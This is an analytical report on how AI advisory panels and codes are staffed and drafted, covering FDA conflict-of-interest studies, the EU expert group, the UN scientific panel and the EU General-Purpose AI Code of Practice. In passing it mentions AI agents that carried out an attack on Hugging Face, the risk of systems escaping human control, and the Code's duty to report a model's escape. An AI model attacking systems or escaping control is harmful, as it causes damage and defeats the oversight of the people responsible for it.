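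AI researchers can judge whether a test supports the claim a company bases on it. A panel without AI researchers might accept that a safeguard stops 99 per cent of attacks and never ask who the attackers were or how long they tried. But researchers in one field have mostly read the same papers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Someone who has spent a career on one danger may rank it above dangers that others have studied. Many researchers also rely on developers for computing power, grants or their next job.

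Scholars of law and policy can predict how a rule will work after legislators pass it, including which words a company's lawyers will attack and whether a regulator could prove a breach. But they are more likely than researchers to take technical claims on trust, and may write a well-drafted rule for a problem the technology doesn't have.

An industry executive knows what a requirement would cost and, unlike a professor, can make a promise on the company's behalf. But executives may shape the rules to suit their employers. A chief executive may also know less about a particular safeguard than the engineer who built it, and a duty of confidentiality may stop either of them from telling the panel about a failed test.

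Lay citizens will bear the risks and have no professional stake in the decision. They are well placed to say how much danger they would accept for which benefits. But they need teaching first, and whoever picks the teachers and the reading can steer the result.

### Interactional expertise

Critics often complain that the governance scholars on AI panels are not specialists. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what kind of knowledge a panel member needs. In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds. A person with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as training a model. A person with interactional expertise can't do the work but has enough command of the field's language to follow its arguments and question its specialists.

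Collins later tested the idea on himself. He had spent more than 30 years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing any of their physics. One of those physicists wrote seven questions about the field, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist each answered them. Nine researchers then read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the real physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two picked Collins.

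This was a small test, and the questions required no mathematics. But the result makes it plausible that an outsider can learn to discuss a science at a specialist's level, which is roughly what a panel member has to do when a developer's engineer gives evidence.

Collins and Evans thought, however, that people acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time talking with specialists, and they ranked knowledge gained only from reading the specialists' papers below it. Someone who only reads the papers doesn't know which results researchers have quietly stopped believing. By this standard, a government needn't worry that a law professor is a non-specialist if the professor has worked alongside AI researchers for years, as one of California's advisers in 2026 had, but it should worry if the professor has only read a dozen safety reports.

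AI also changes faster than gravitational-wave physics did while Collins was learning it. A scholar who could hold a good conversation with engineers in 2023 may now ask about methods they have abandoned. A government could cheaply check whether candidates' knowledge is current with a version of Collins's test, in which candidates and working engineers answer the same questions and other engineers try to tell the two groups apart.

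Interactional expertise addresses only part of the complaint. It helps a panel member ask for the right test results, but it doesn't oblige a company to provide them. Kemeny knew nothing about reactors at first, and his subpoenas and staff engineers helped him more than fluency in the subject would have.

The distinction also widens the pool of useful members. Collins and Evans discussed the sheep farmers of Cumbria in north-west England, whose land received radioactive fallout from Chernobyl in 1986. Government scientists needed the farmers' knowledge of how their flocks grazed on the hills, but largely ignored it. The farmers had contributory expertise without any qualifications. On an AI panel, the equivalent might be a self-taught tester who is good at breaking safeguards.

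### How financial ties affected votes on drugs

The best available evidence on how financial ties affect a panel's conclusions concerns the committees of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines. No comparable body of evidence exists for AI panels. FDA committee members vote on matters such as whether to recommend approval, and they declare their financial interests, so researchers can compare their votes with those interests.

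In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had financial ties to the company seeking approval with members who had no ties to any affected company.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties |
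|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 times as high |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance |
| A seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times as high |

If a member with no ties had an even chance of voting for the sponsor, a similar member with ties only to the sponsor would have about a 60 per cent chance, and one who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor about an 83 per cent chance.

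The kind of tie also mattered. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press release about the study, adds that members who owned a stake only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, tended to vote more favourably. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members with no ties.

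Two earlier, smaller studies had found no statistically significant link, according to the release. The effect also does not seem to change many outcomes. At 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004, excluding everyone with a declared conflict would not have changed the majority on any drug.

These figures also don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may choose doctors who already like the product for their advisory boards. This matters less than one might expect for a government choosing a panel, because a panel full of people who already like a company will lean towards it whether or not its money shaped their views.

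Financial conflicts of interest are more clearly linked to what witnesses say than to how panel members vote. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on members' votes. But members of the public who spoke at meetings were consistently more likely to favour the drug if they had financial conflicts, with odds three to six times as high. About a quarter of speakers disclosed such a conflict. Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences, conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings* reports a figure of 43 per cent for 161 more recent meetings, from 2015 to 2023. A panel that does no original research and learns mainly from willing witnesses should ask them about their interests as carefully as it asks its members.

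Lay members can have ties to industry too. The FDA's committees include representatives of patients and consumers, many of whom help to run advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked up who had funded those groups. At 38 per cent of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group that drug companies funded. At 11 per cent, the sponsor of the drug under review had funded the group, and the representatives often did not disclose the connection at the meeting. The study did not test whether these ties changed any votes.

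The results apply only loosely to AI. An FDA committee usually considers one company's product, so a member who also has ties to its rivals has reasons to lean either way. A safety standard for AI would bind all the large developers at once, so a panel member who consults for three of them may favor none of them over the others and still dislike regulation. The reassuring finding about members with several ties therefore doesn't apply to AI panels, but the warning about exclusive ties and advisory boards probably does.

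### Balance and disclosure rules

American law deals separately with a committee's range of opinion and its members' financial interests. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It also requires the committee's creators to make sure that neither the appointing official nor any special interest inappropriately influences its advice.

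The Act doesn't define balance, and some courts have refused to enforce the requirement because they found no standard for judging it. Others have enforced it. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the law because all its members came from law enforcement.

The conflict-of-interest rules for panel members depend on why they were appointed. Someone appointed for their own judgement counts as a special government employee, must disclose financial interests to the agency, and needs a waiver to take part in a matter that affects those interests. Someone appointed to represent an industry or another group faces no such restriction, because representatives are expected to be partial. A government that puts an AI executive on a panel should make clear which role the executive holds.

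What panel members disclose to an agency may also never reach the public. The FDA can grant waivers that let members take part despite a relationship that might make them look partial. Kanter and Mankowitz report that it issues these waivers at 27 per cent of meetings and has never published them.

The National Academies, the private scientific bodies that advise the American government, follow a stricter version of these rules under a 1997 amendment to the Act. They must keep their committees balanced, publish the names and short biographies of the people they intend to appoint, and let the public comment. They may not appoint anyone with a relevant conflict of interest unless they decide the conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclose it.

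The Academies distinguish a conflict of interest from a point of view. A member who has long argued that AI is dangerous, or that the danger is exaggerated, has a point of view, and the remedy is to appoint someone who disagrees. A member who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest, and appointing a second member with shares in a rival does not remove it.

Former employees of AI companies know what happens inside a developer and may have left because they disagreed with it, but some still own its shares. A panel that bars everyone with a financial tie could lose most of the people who have trained a frontier model. The Academies' rule is sensible here because it allows an exception but makes the institution defend it in public.

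### The EU expert group and its red lines

Four AI bodies since 2018 have given companies very different roles.

| Body | Membership | Role of technology companies | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU High-Level Expert Group, 2018–20 | 52 experts, half of them from industry | Members who negotiated the text | Voluntary guidelines and policy proposals |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | More than 30 writers under an academic chair | Reviewers of a draft | An assessment of evidence |
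| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 40 experts | Four members work mainly for large US technology firms | An assessment of evidence |
| AI for Good Global Commission, 2026 | Executives, heads of state and officials | Members and a co-chair | Plans for joint action |

The European Commission asked the High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines for AI. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 23 of its 52 members came from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM, and that lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26. Four members were ethics specialists, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection or civil rights.

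The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the four, has said that the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to list "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. By his account, they held several workshops and proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are.

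Industry members then pressed to remove the term from the whole document. The published text uses neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It describes concerns, and tensions between principles that developers should weigh up. Metzinger (2019) wrote in slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, three weeks before publication, that no non-negotiable red lines were left and that industry dominated the guidelines.

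Metzinger lost this argument, so his account is not neutral. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, supported it. She said that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group for large technology companies, had made sure that the term disappeared. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out. Anyone can confirm that the words are missing, but the account of who removed them comes from people who lost the argument.

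Company members and the others also did not always take opposite sides. Bergmann worked for a company and helped write the red lines. Two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to resign over a section on long-term risks such as systems escaping human control. The group cut it to a footnote recording that members disagreed. A panel with no industry members might well have cut that section too.

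Metzinger called it "ethics washing" when companies used long ethical debates to delay legislation. Yet according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, although they were a compromise he was not proud of. Klöver and Fanta also found them unusually concrete about what principles such as transparency would require.

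Some of the red lines dropped in 2019 still became law. A few months after they were dropped, the same group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, a policy paper published in February 2020, disappointed many members, and some complained that it ignored most of their detailed proposals, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. But the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring, restricts the police's use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires chatbots to reveal that they are machines. Three of Metzinger's four subjects thus became law in some form because elected politicians took them up, and the industry-heavy panel, which could weaken only its own text, had no veto over Parliament.

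### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI, and its organisers gave companies a much smaller role. More than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research institutes, drafted the second edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), under Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry.

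Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers. They could point out errors and argue against a conclusion, but the writers had full discretion over the content. This arrangement gets much of the benefit of industry's knowledge without giving companies a vote. Governments had no vote either, and their nominees gave only technical feedback.

The writers made no specific policy recommendations. This probably made it easier for countries with opposing policies to take part, and it kept the writers to questions where their expertise is relevant. Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that progress in AI was outpacing efforts to manage its risks, which left the next step to policymakers. A government that wants a standard must still find someone else to write it.

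The same people also appear on several bodies. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on it. Two of the report's writers were lead writers of California's 2025 report. Experts this prominent are natural choices, but choosing them means the overlap between the California and international reports extends to the UN panel.

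### The UN scientific panel

When the UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI, most governments agreed that it should be independent of technology companies. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so. Under the resolution, donations to the panel should be public, but nobody has to publish the conflict-of-interest declarations.

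Oweke notes that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. United Nations' *Panel Members* lists them at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, and another member is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Most of the rest are academics. Industry's share is therefore far smaller than in the EU's group, and the members who work for companies are mostly scientists rather than lobbyists.

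The UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). An American representative objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Ukraine, which abstained, was worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

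The members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI prepared their preliminary report over one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. A week after it appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers could not check the panel's independence. The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for their support, but doesn't give amounts or conditions. The panel also had not published its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

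Other bodies handle experts' declarations of interest better than the UN's AI panel does. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN's AI panel could set up a searchable database like the European Medicines Agency's within weeks.

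Their complaint about consensus is also fair. The General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as agreement, but it presents its findings as a "broad consensus" that no member is expected to endorse in full. Readers therefore can't tell which points members disputed, or how many members disputed them. The report does list subjects on which the panel could draw no confident conclusion, including AI's effect on jobs and whether existing rules work. That list shows where the evidence is thin, but someone writing a rule would often find it more useful to know where the 40 experts read the same evidence differently.

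Tucker and colleagues also ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get so much more attention than the harms of systems already in use, and note that these priorities match the research interests of some prominent members. Dignum has taken a side in this debate before, when she threatened to leave the EU's group over a passage on long-term risks. The critics' main request is that the panel explain how it chose and ranked its topics, which would be reasonable from either side. Without a published method, it is hard to judge the panel's choice of topics or its reliance on evidence from developers, which they also criticise.

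Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces another problem to the panel's outlook. The panel's report defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, whereas the OECD's 2019 definition mentioned objectives set by humans. Salvaggio argues that leaving people out of the definition makes it harder to hold developers responsible, and connects the change with Bengio's concern about systems that act in ways nobody intended. The wording does have this weakness, but it doesn't show what the panel's 40 members think, and elsewhere the report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

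The UN has answered some of these points in general terms. Its FAQ, which predates the criticism, says that disclosure helps to keep the panel impartial and that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. By contrast, governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. The UN went further on financial interests. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Ahmed's investigation had described close ties between the panel and donors who financed the AI companies the panel assesses. The acknowledgement is useful, but readers also need to know who has which interest and whether that person stepped aside from the relevant discussion.

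Knowing a member's employer helps readers decide what to check, but it doesn't settle whether the member is right. At a UN event that month, a reporter asked the panel about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Joëlle Barral, the member from Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. That answer suits her employer, but Maria Ressa, a panel co-chair and journalist who has spent years criticising technology companies, also said the truth was more nuanced than the apocalyptic version.

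The panel was also blunt despite Barral's presence. In its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face, it warned that the traditional model of safeguarding AI is "unravelling", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, which leaves time to publish declarations and record dissent before then.

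### Commissions of executives

On the day the scientific panel published its report, news came of another UN-backed body with a very different membership, the AI for Good Global Commission. It belongs to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and Rwandan President Paul Kagame would lead it. The first members included the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft, and co-founders of Anthropic and Cohere. The others were the agency's head, the president of Estonia and policymakers from five more countries. The list did not include an independent AI researcher or a consumer group.

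Benioff said that the first meeting would deal with AI infrastructure, trust and safety, and faster progress in health, education, food security and disaster response. Executives are a sensible choice for some of this, since a commission that wants data centres in countries that have none needs people who can decide to build them. But executives should not judge whether their own models are safe enough, and a UN emblem on the report might make readers think the judgement was independent. The two UN bodies are also linked, because Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the scientific panel and its chief executive co-chairs the commission.

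A panel's membership can influence which problems it notices and how it answers them. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, convened a commission on AI whose corporate members came from companies worth nearly $18 trillion, about a quarter of the American stock market. In 2026 the commission expressed concern about Americans' distrust of AI, largely because it could make it harder for the United States to compete with China. The commission recommended uses of AI that would bring people more direct benefits. That may be good advice, but a person who fears losing a job to AI would probably have addressed job losses first.

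### What a citizens' jury decided

The most accurate AI systems are often the hardest to explain, and experts had argued for years about whether accuracy or explanation matters more. The EU's expert group had said that people should be able to demand an explanation whenever an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives, even if this might make the system less accurate. In 2019, researchers in Manchester and Britain's data protection regulator asked members of the public whether they would make the same choice.

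Two citizens' juries, which are small versions of a citizens' assembly, each brought together 18 people chosen to reflect the wider population. Each jury met for five days, heard from expert witnesses and deliberated. Jurors compared three imaginary AI systems, ranging from a very accurate one with no explanations to a less accurate one with full explanations. They voted on which they would prefer for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and deciding which offenders to offer rehabilitation.

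Van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that jurors preferred accuracy to explanation for the two medical uses, but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors reasoned that a wrong diagnosis can do irreparable harm, whereas an explanation can help a rejected applicant do better next time. They also thought explanations help people detect bias.

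The jurors drew finer distinctions than a general right to an explanation would. They did not need to know how to build any of the systems, because the organisers told them how accurate each one was. But relying on those figures is also the method's weak point. Thirty-six people chose among invented options, and they might have voted the other way if the organisers had made the most accurate system only slightly better than the alternatives. The juries also considered everyday uses of AI, not catastrophic risks, for which experts could not have supplied such precise figures.

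A deliberative poll uses a larger sample, so its results are less likely to depend on who happened to be chosen. In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one with Meta for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read balanced briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Majorities in every country thought it was acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans and to draw on a user's past conversations, provided users knew.

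Meta, which makes chatbots, paid for the poll, and the participants discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build more powerful ones. Randomly selected citizens have few conflicts of interest, but a sponsor can still influence what they decide by choosing the question. A government that holds an assembly on AI should have someone other than a developer write the agenda, or let the citizens add to it.

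### Different panels for facts and for values

A government that wants to find out whether a shutdown method works or how often a safeguard fails needs a panel made up mainly of technical researchers. They should come from different institutions and include people who have tested models themselves. One or two governance scholars who can discuss the research fluently with specialists, without doing it themselves, would be valuable because they can notice assumptions the specialists all share. Developers' engineers should give evidence and review the draft, as they did for the International AI Safety Report, but should not vote on the conclusions. The panel should publish its members' interests and the points on which they disagreed.

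An expert panel has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. A jury of randomly chosen citizens would be a better choice, with researchers, companies and people harmed by AI as witnesses. Legal scholars can then turn the jury's decision into a workable rule, and elected legislators should have the final vote, since 36 jurors cannot bind a country. The Warnock Committee suggests that a mixed group of professionals can also do this job well, although Parliament gave its answer authority.

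The two panels could work in turn, with researchers reporting how often a safeguard fails and what a failure could lead to, and citizens then deciding whether that is acceptable. But researchers also make value judgements when they choose which dangers to measure, so citizens should be able to send questions back to them. For instance, if the researchers had tested only for weapons, citizens could ask for the failure rate of a safeguard that protects children.

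This takes longer than appointing a single committee, and a government with two months may have to settle for one. The government could still have the technical members vote on the factual findings and the whole committee vote on how much risk to accept, then publish the two votes separately. Executives could tell the committee in public what each option would cost, without taking part in either vote.

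## What makes a recommendation specific enough to serve as a standard?

Once a committee has voted on the facts and on how much risk to accept, someone has to write the result as a recommendation that a company can follow and an inspector can check. Panels often have trouble with this step. For example, they can easily agree that "developers should be more transparent about safety," because a member who wants every test result published and a member who wants a yearly brochure can both vote for it. Since either would satisfy that wording, a company that has to comply will probably publish only the brochure.

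Seven questions help to tell a standard from a wish:

1. Who is bound?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. What must they do?
4. By when?
5. What evidence shows that they complied?
6. Who checks?
7. What follows a breach?

The seven questions cover what an inspector would need to know before accusing a company of breaking a rule. They are not an official or legal test. A panel doesn't have to answer all seven itself, but it should name the body that will answer any it leaves open.

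### From a vague sentence to a checkable rule

Suppose a panel wants to improve the sentence about transparency. "Developers" might include a student who adjusts a free model at home, so the panel limits the duty to companies that have trained a model above a computing threshold. "Be more transparent" becomes a duty to publish the results of safety tests, with dangerous details removed. The obvious trigger is a model's release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had not released. The panel therefore starts the clock when a company's own staff begin using the model. The rule might then read:

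> A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish the results of its tests for hacking and biological weapons skills within 30 days of first using the model internally. It must keep all its test records for five years. Each year, an auditor chosen by the state compares the records with what the company published. The company pays a fine for each result it left out.

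| Question | Answer in the example | What the panel needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Companies that have trained a model above the threshold | A decision, plus technical evidence on which models the threshold would catch |
| What triggers the duty? | First internal use | Evidence on when harm can start, which investigators have published |
| What must they do? | Publish results of two kinds of test | Technical evidence on which tests reveal danger |
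| By when? | 30 days | A decision, after asking companies how long the work takes |
| What evidence shows compliance? | Test records, kept for five years | Technical evidence on which records would expose a missing result |
| Who checks? | An auditor whom the state has chosen | A decision |
| What follows a breach? | A fine for each missing result | A decision |

Under the draft rule, a company that runs no tests has nothing to publish and owes no fine, so the rule rewards the least careful developers. To fix this, the panel must require a minimum set of tests. A panel that has never tested a model is poorly qualified to choose them, but it could ask a testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute to publish the list and revise it every year.

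The rule also forbids nothing, so a company could publish alarming results and carry on. To prevent that, the panel would have to set a maximum test score, which requires evidence from inside the companies.

### The US commission that drafted its own bills

A panel can make its advice easier to use by drafting the legislation itself. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, did this for military and economic policy on AI. Members of Congress nominated 12 of its 15 commissioners, two government departments nominated the other three, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its charter provided for 26 staff and about $5 million a year, according to Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021).

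NSCAI's 756-page *Final Report*, published in March 2021, gives broad recommendations in its main chapters and sets out the steps each government department should take in separate "blueprints". It explains that the commission aimed for "as much specificity as possible" and therefore attached draft legislation and executive orders. A legislator who agreed with a proposal could copy the text into a bill.

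The commission also published recommendations before its final report. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* came out shortly after the president's annual budget request, when Congress was deciding on the next year's spending. By the commission's own count, 19 of its recommendations entered the defence act for fiscal 2021, which Congress approved in December 2020. Leishman (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, gives the figure as more than 19. Good timing probably contributed to these early successes. The draft bills in the final report can't explain them, because that report appeared three months after Congress acted.

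One of the 19 made the director of the Pentagon's AI centre report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. It is short, but it specifies who must report to whom, so anyone with an organisation chart can check whether the Pentagon complied.

Congress took up more of the commission's ideas in the defence act for fiscal 2022, though the official *FY22 NDAA Executive Summary* refers only to "a number of recommendations". An analyst quoted by CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, called the act a solid first step but had wanted stronger measures on recruiting talent and more investment in research infrastructure. The commission's largest funding request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. Three years later, the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* still treated that sum as a goal. By one rough estimate, Congress and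 the executive branch had carried out about a fifth of the commission's recommendations by the end of 2024.

That share looks low beside the record of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised Congress on cyber security in the same period, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. In December 2020, FDD (2020), another think tank, reported that Congress was about to adopt 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations in a single act. That count leaves out recommendations that didn't need a law.

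The most useful provision for other panels may be section 247 of the fiscal 2022 act. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, it ordered the secretary of defense to report whether the Pentagon intended to carry out each of the commission's recommendations, and to give either a plan or a reason for refusing each one. British inquiries have mostly lacked a similar requirement, so researchers often can't find out what became of the inquiries' advice.

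The commission had an advantage that an AI safety panel would lack, because most of the commission's enacted proposals concerned how the government organises itself or spends money. Congress can order the Pentagon to change a reporting line without fighting industry. A duty on private developers would meet far more opposition, however well the panel drafted it.

Precise drafting also doesn't protect a panel from conflicts of interest. Executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sat on the commission while their companies competed for Pentagon contracts. The commission recommended a Pentagon platform that would draw on "a pool of vetted cloud companies" and urged the department to use commercial AI for its administrative work. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Wired that the commission was "extraordinarily conflicted". The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari,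 replied that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry.

Bajraktari's answer is accurate but doesn't address Whittaker's main worry, that people with a stake in the outcome were writing legislation. Legislators who receive a vague principle have to think about how to apply it, and may notice whom it favours. They can skip that step if they are given a finished clause.

### How the EU's chairs wrote a code for developers

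The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets duties for private developers. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, meaning risks large enough to affect public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act leaves most of the method open, so in 2024 the European Commission brought in independent experts to chair working groups that would write a code specifying it.

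One working group covered transparency and copyright, and three covered safety and security. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the safety groups, with six vice-chairs. Bengio and one of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, also reviewed the draft of California's 2025 report, and another vice-chair, Anka Reuel, helped write it.

The chairs wrote each draft and then collected comments on it. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to respond to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) through a survey. In that draft, the chairs admitted that they had mainly refined individual provisions and had not yet made the parts fit together. They also explained their choices, so critics could dispute their reasoning.

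The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March. The chairs kept the Code's objectives but revised its commitments and measures in response to comments, then asked for more comments. They also held workshops with the developers that the Code would cover. The workshops made sense because these companies knew what they could deliver, but they also gave the companies an extra chance to soften the text.

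The second draft of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* had three layers: commitments, measures for carrying them out, and key performance indicators for judging the results. The final safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has ten commitments with measures under them but no separate indicators. Dropping the indicators makes the chapter easier to read, but they could have helped an inspector.

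Some of the measures are still precise enough to check. For example, a company must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test of a model, so that officials can see more than the score. If outside evaluators find a problem, the company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The chairs were also specific about security without claiming to have measured it. The threats each company must protect its models against include a group of outside attackers about as capable as ten experienced professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A company's engineers can design defences against such a group, and a tester can imitate one, even though nobody can prove that ten is the right number.

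### The commitment on serious incidents

Commitment 9 of the safety chapter, on reporting serious incidents, answers most of the seven questions. It applies to companies that sign the Code and provide a model with systemic risk. The duty starts when a company learns that its model led to a serious incident, directly or indirectly, or has good reason to suspect it. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

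| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The first report goes to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The company must describe the harm and its victims, the dates of the incident and the chain of events. It must also identify the model involved and give the available material on the model's role. It must explain what it has done or plans to do in response, and what it thinks the authorities should do. If it doesn't know something yet, it has to record that.

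The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It then has 60 days to send a final report, which must analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. It must keep its records for at least five years.

A company could try to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Samwald and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring companies to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users where to report problems. They also stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

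A company has ten days to report a death but only two to report damage to a power grid, perhaps because a failing grid may put many more people in danger and others need to respond sooner. The chairs didn't need an experiment to choose these deadlines. They took three of the four from the AI Act's existing rules for providers of high-risk AI systems and added a five-day limit for cyber incidents.

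The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under this wording, even without deaths or injuries. OpenAI would then have had to report it within five days of learning about its model's role. Lawyers might still dispute whether the duty covers a model that the company had never offered in Europe. The Code applies to a model's whole life, including development, but its legal force comes from an Act about models on the European market.

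Other parts of the Code are much looser. Companies must decide whether their risks are "acceptable", using risk tiers they define themselves. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe a level that the model hasn't reached. An inspector can check both conditions, but a company with a high tolerance for danger could still meet them. Many measures must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". This definition would not settle an argument between a company and a regulator.

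The recommendations are precise roughly where the available knowledge allowed it. The chairs could simply choose a reporting deadline, but setting an acceptable level of risk for biological weapons would have required evidence that nobody had and a political judgement that nobody had asked them to make.

### Who signed, and what enforcement means in 2026

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

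Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, while a signatory can point to the Code and face less paperwork. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. However, Samwald and colleagues note that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

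The Code sets no fines of its own, but the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. The Office gained the first of these powers in August 2026, only a few months ago, so it is too early to judge the Code by its enforcement.

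Much will depend on how the AI Office interprets the Code's vaguer words. The signatories have set up a taskforce, which the Office chairs, to apply the Code consistently. This could give "appropriate" a shared meaning, but it also lets companies help interpret their own duties. Outsiders will need to see the results to know whether the meaning has become weaker.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers, and thought it might shape practice elsewhere. The EU's earlier High-Level Expert Group wrote voluntary guidelines that no regulator enforced. The Code's chairs were probably no wiser than that group, but they were writing for an Act that already set penalties.

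### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

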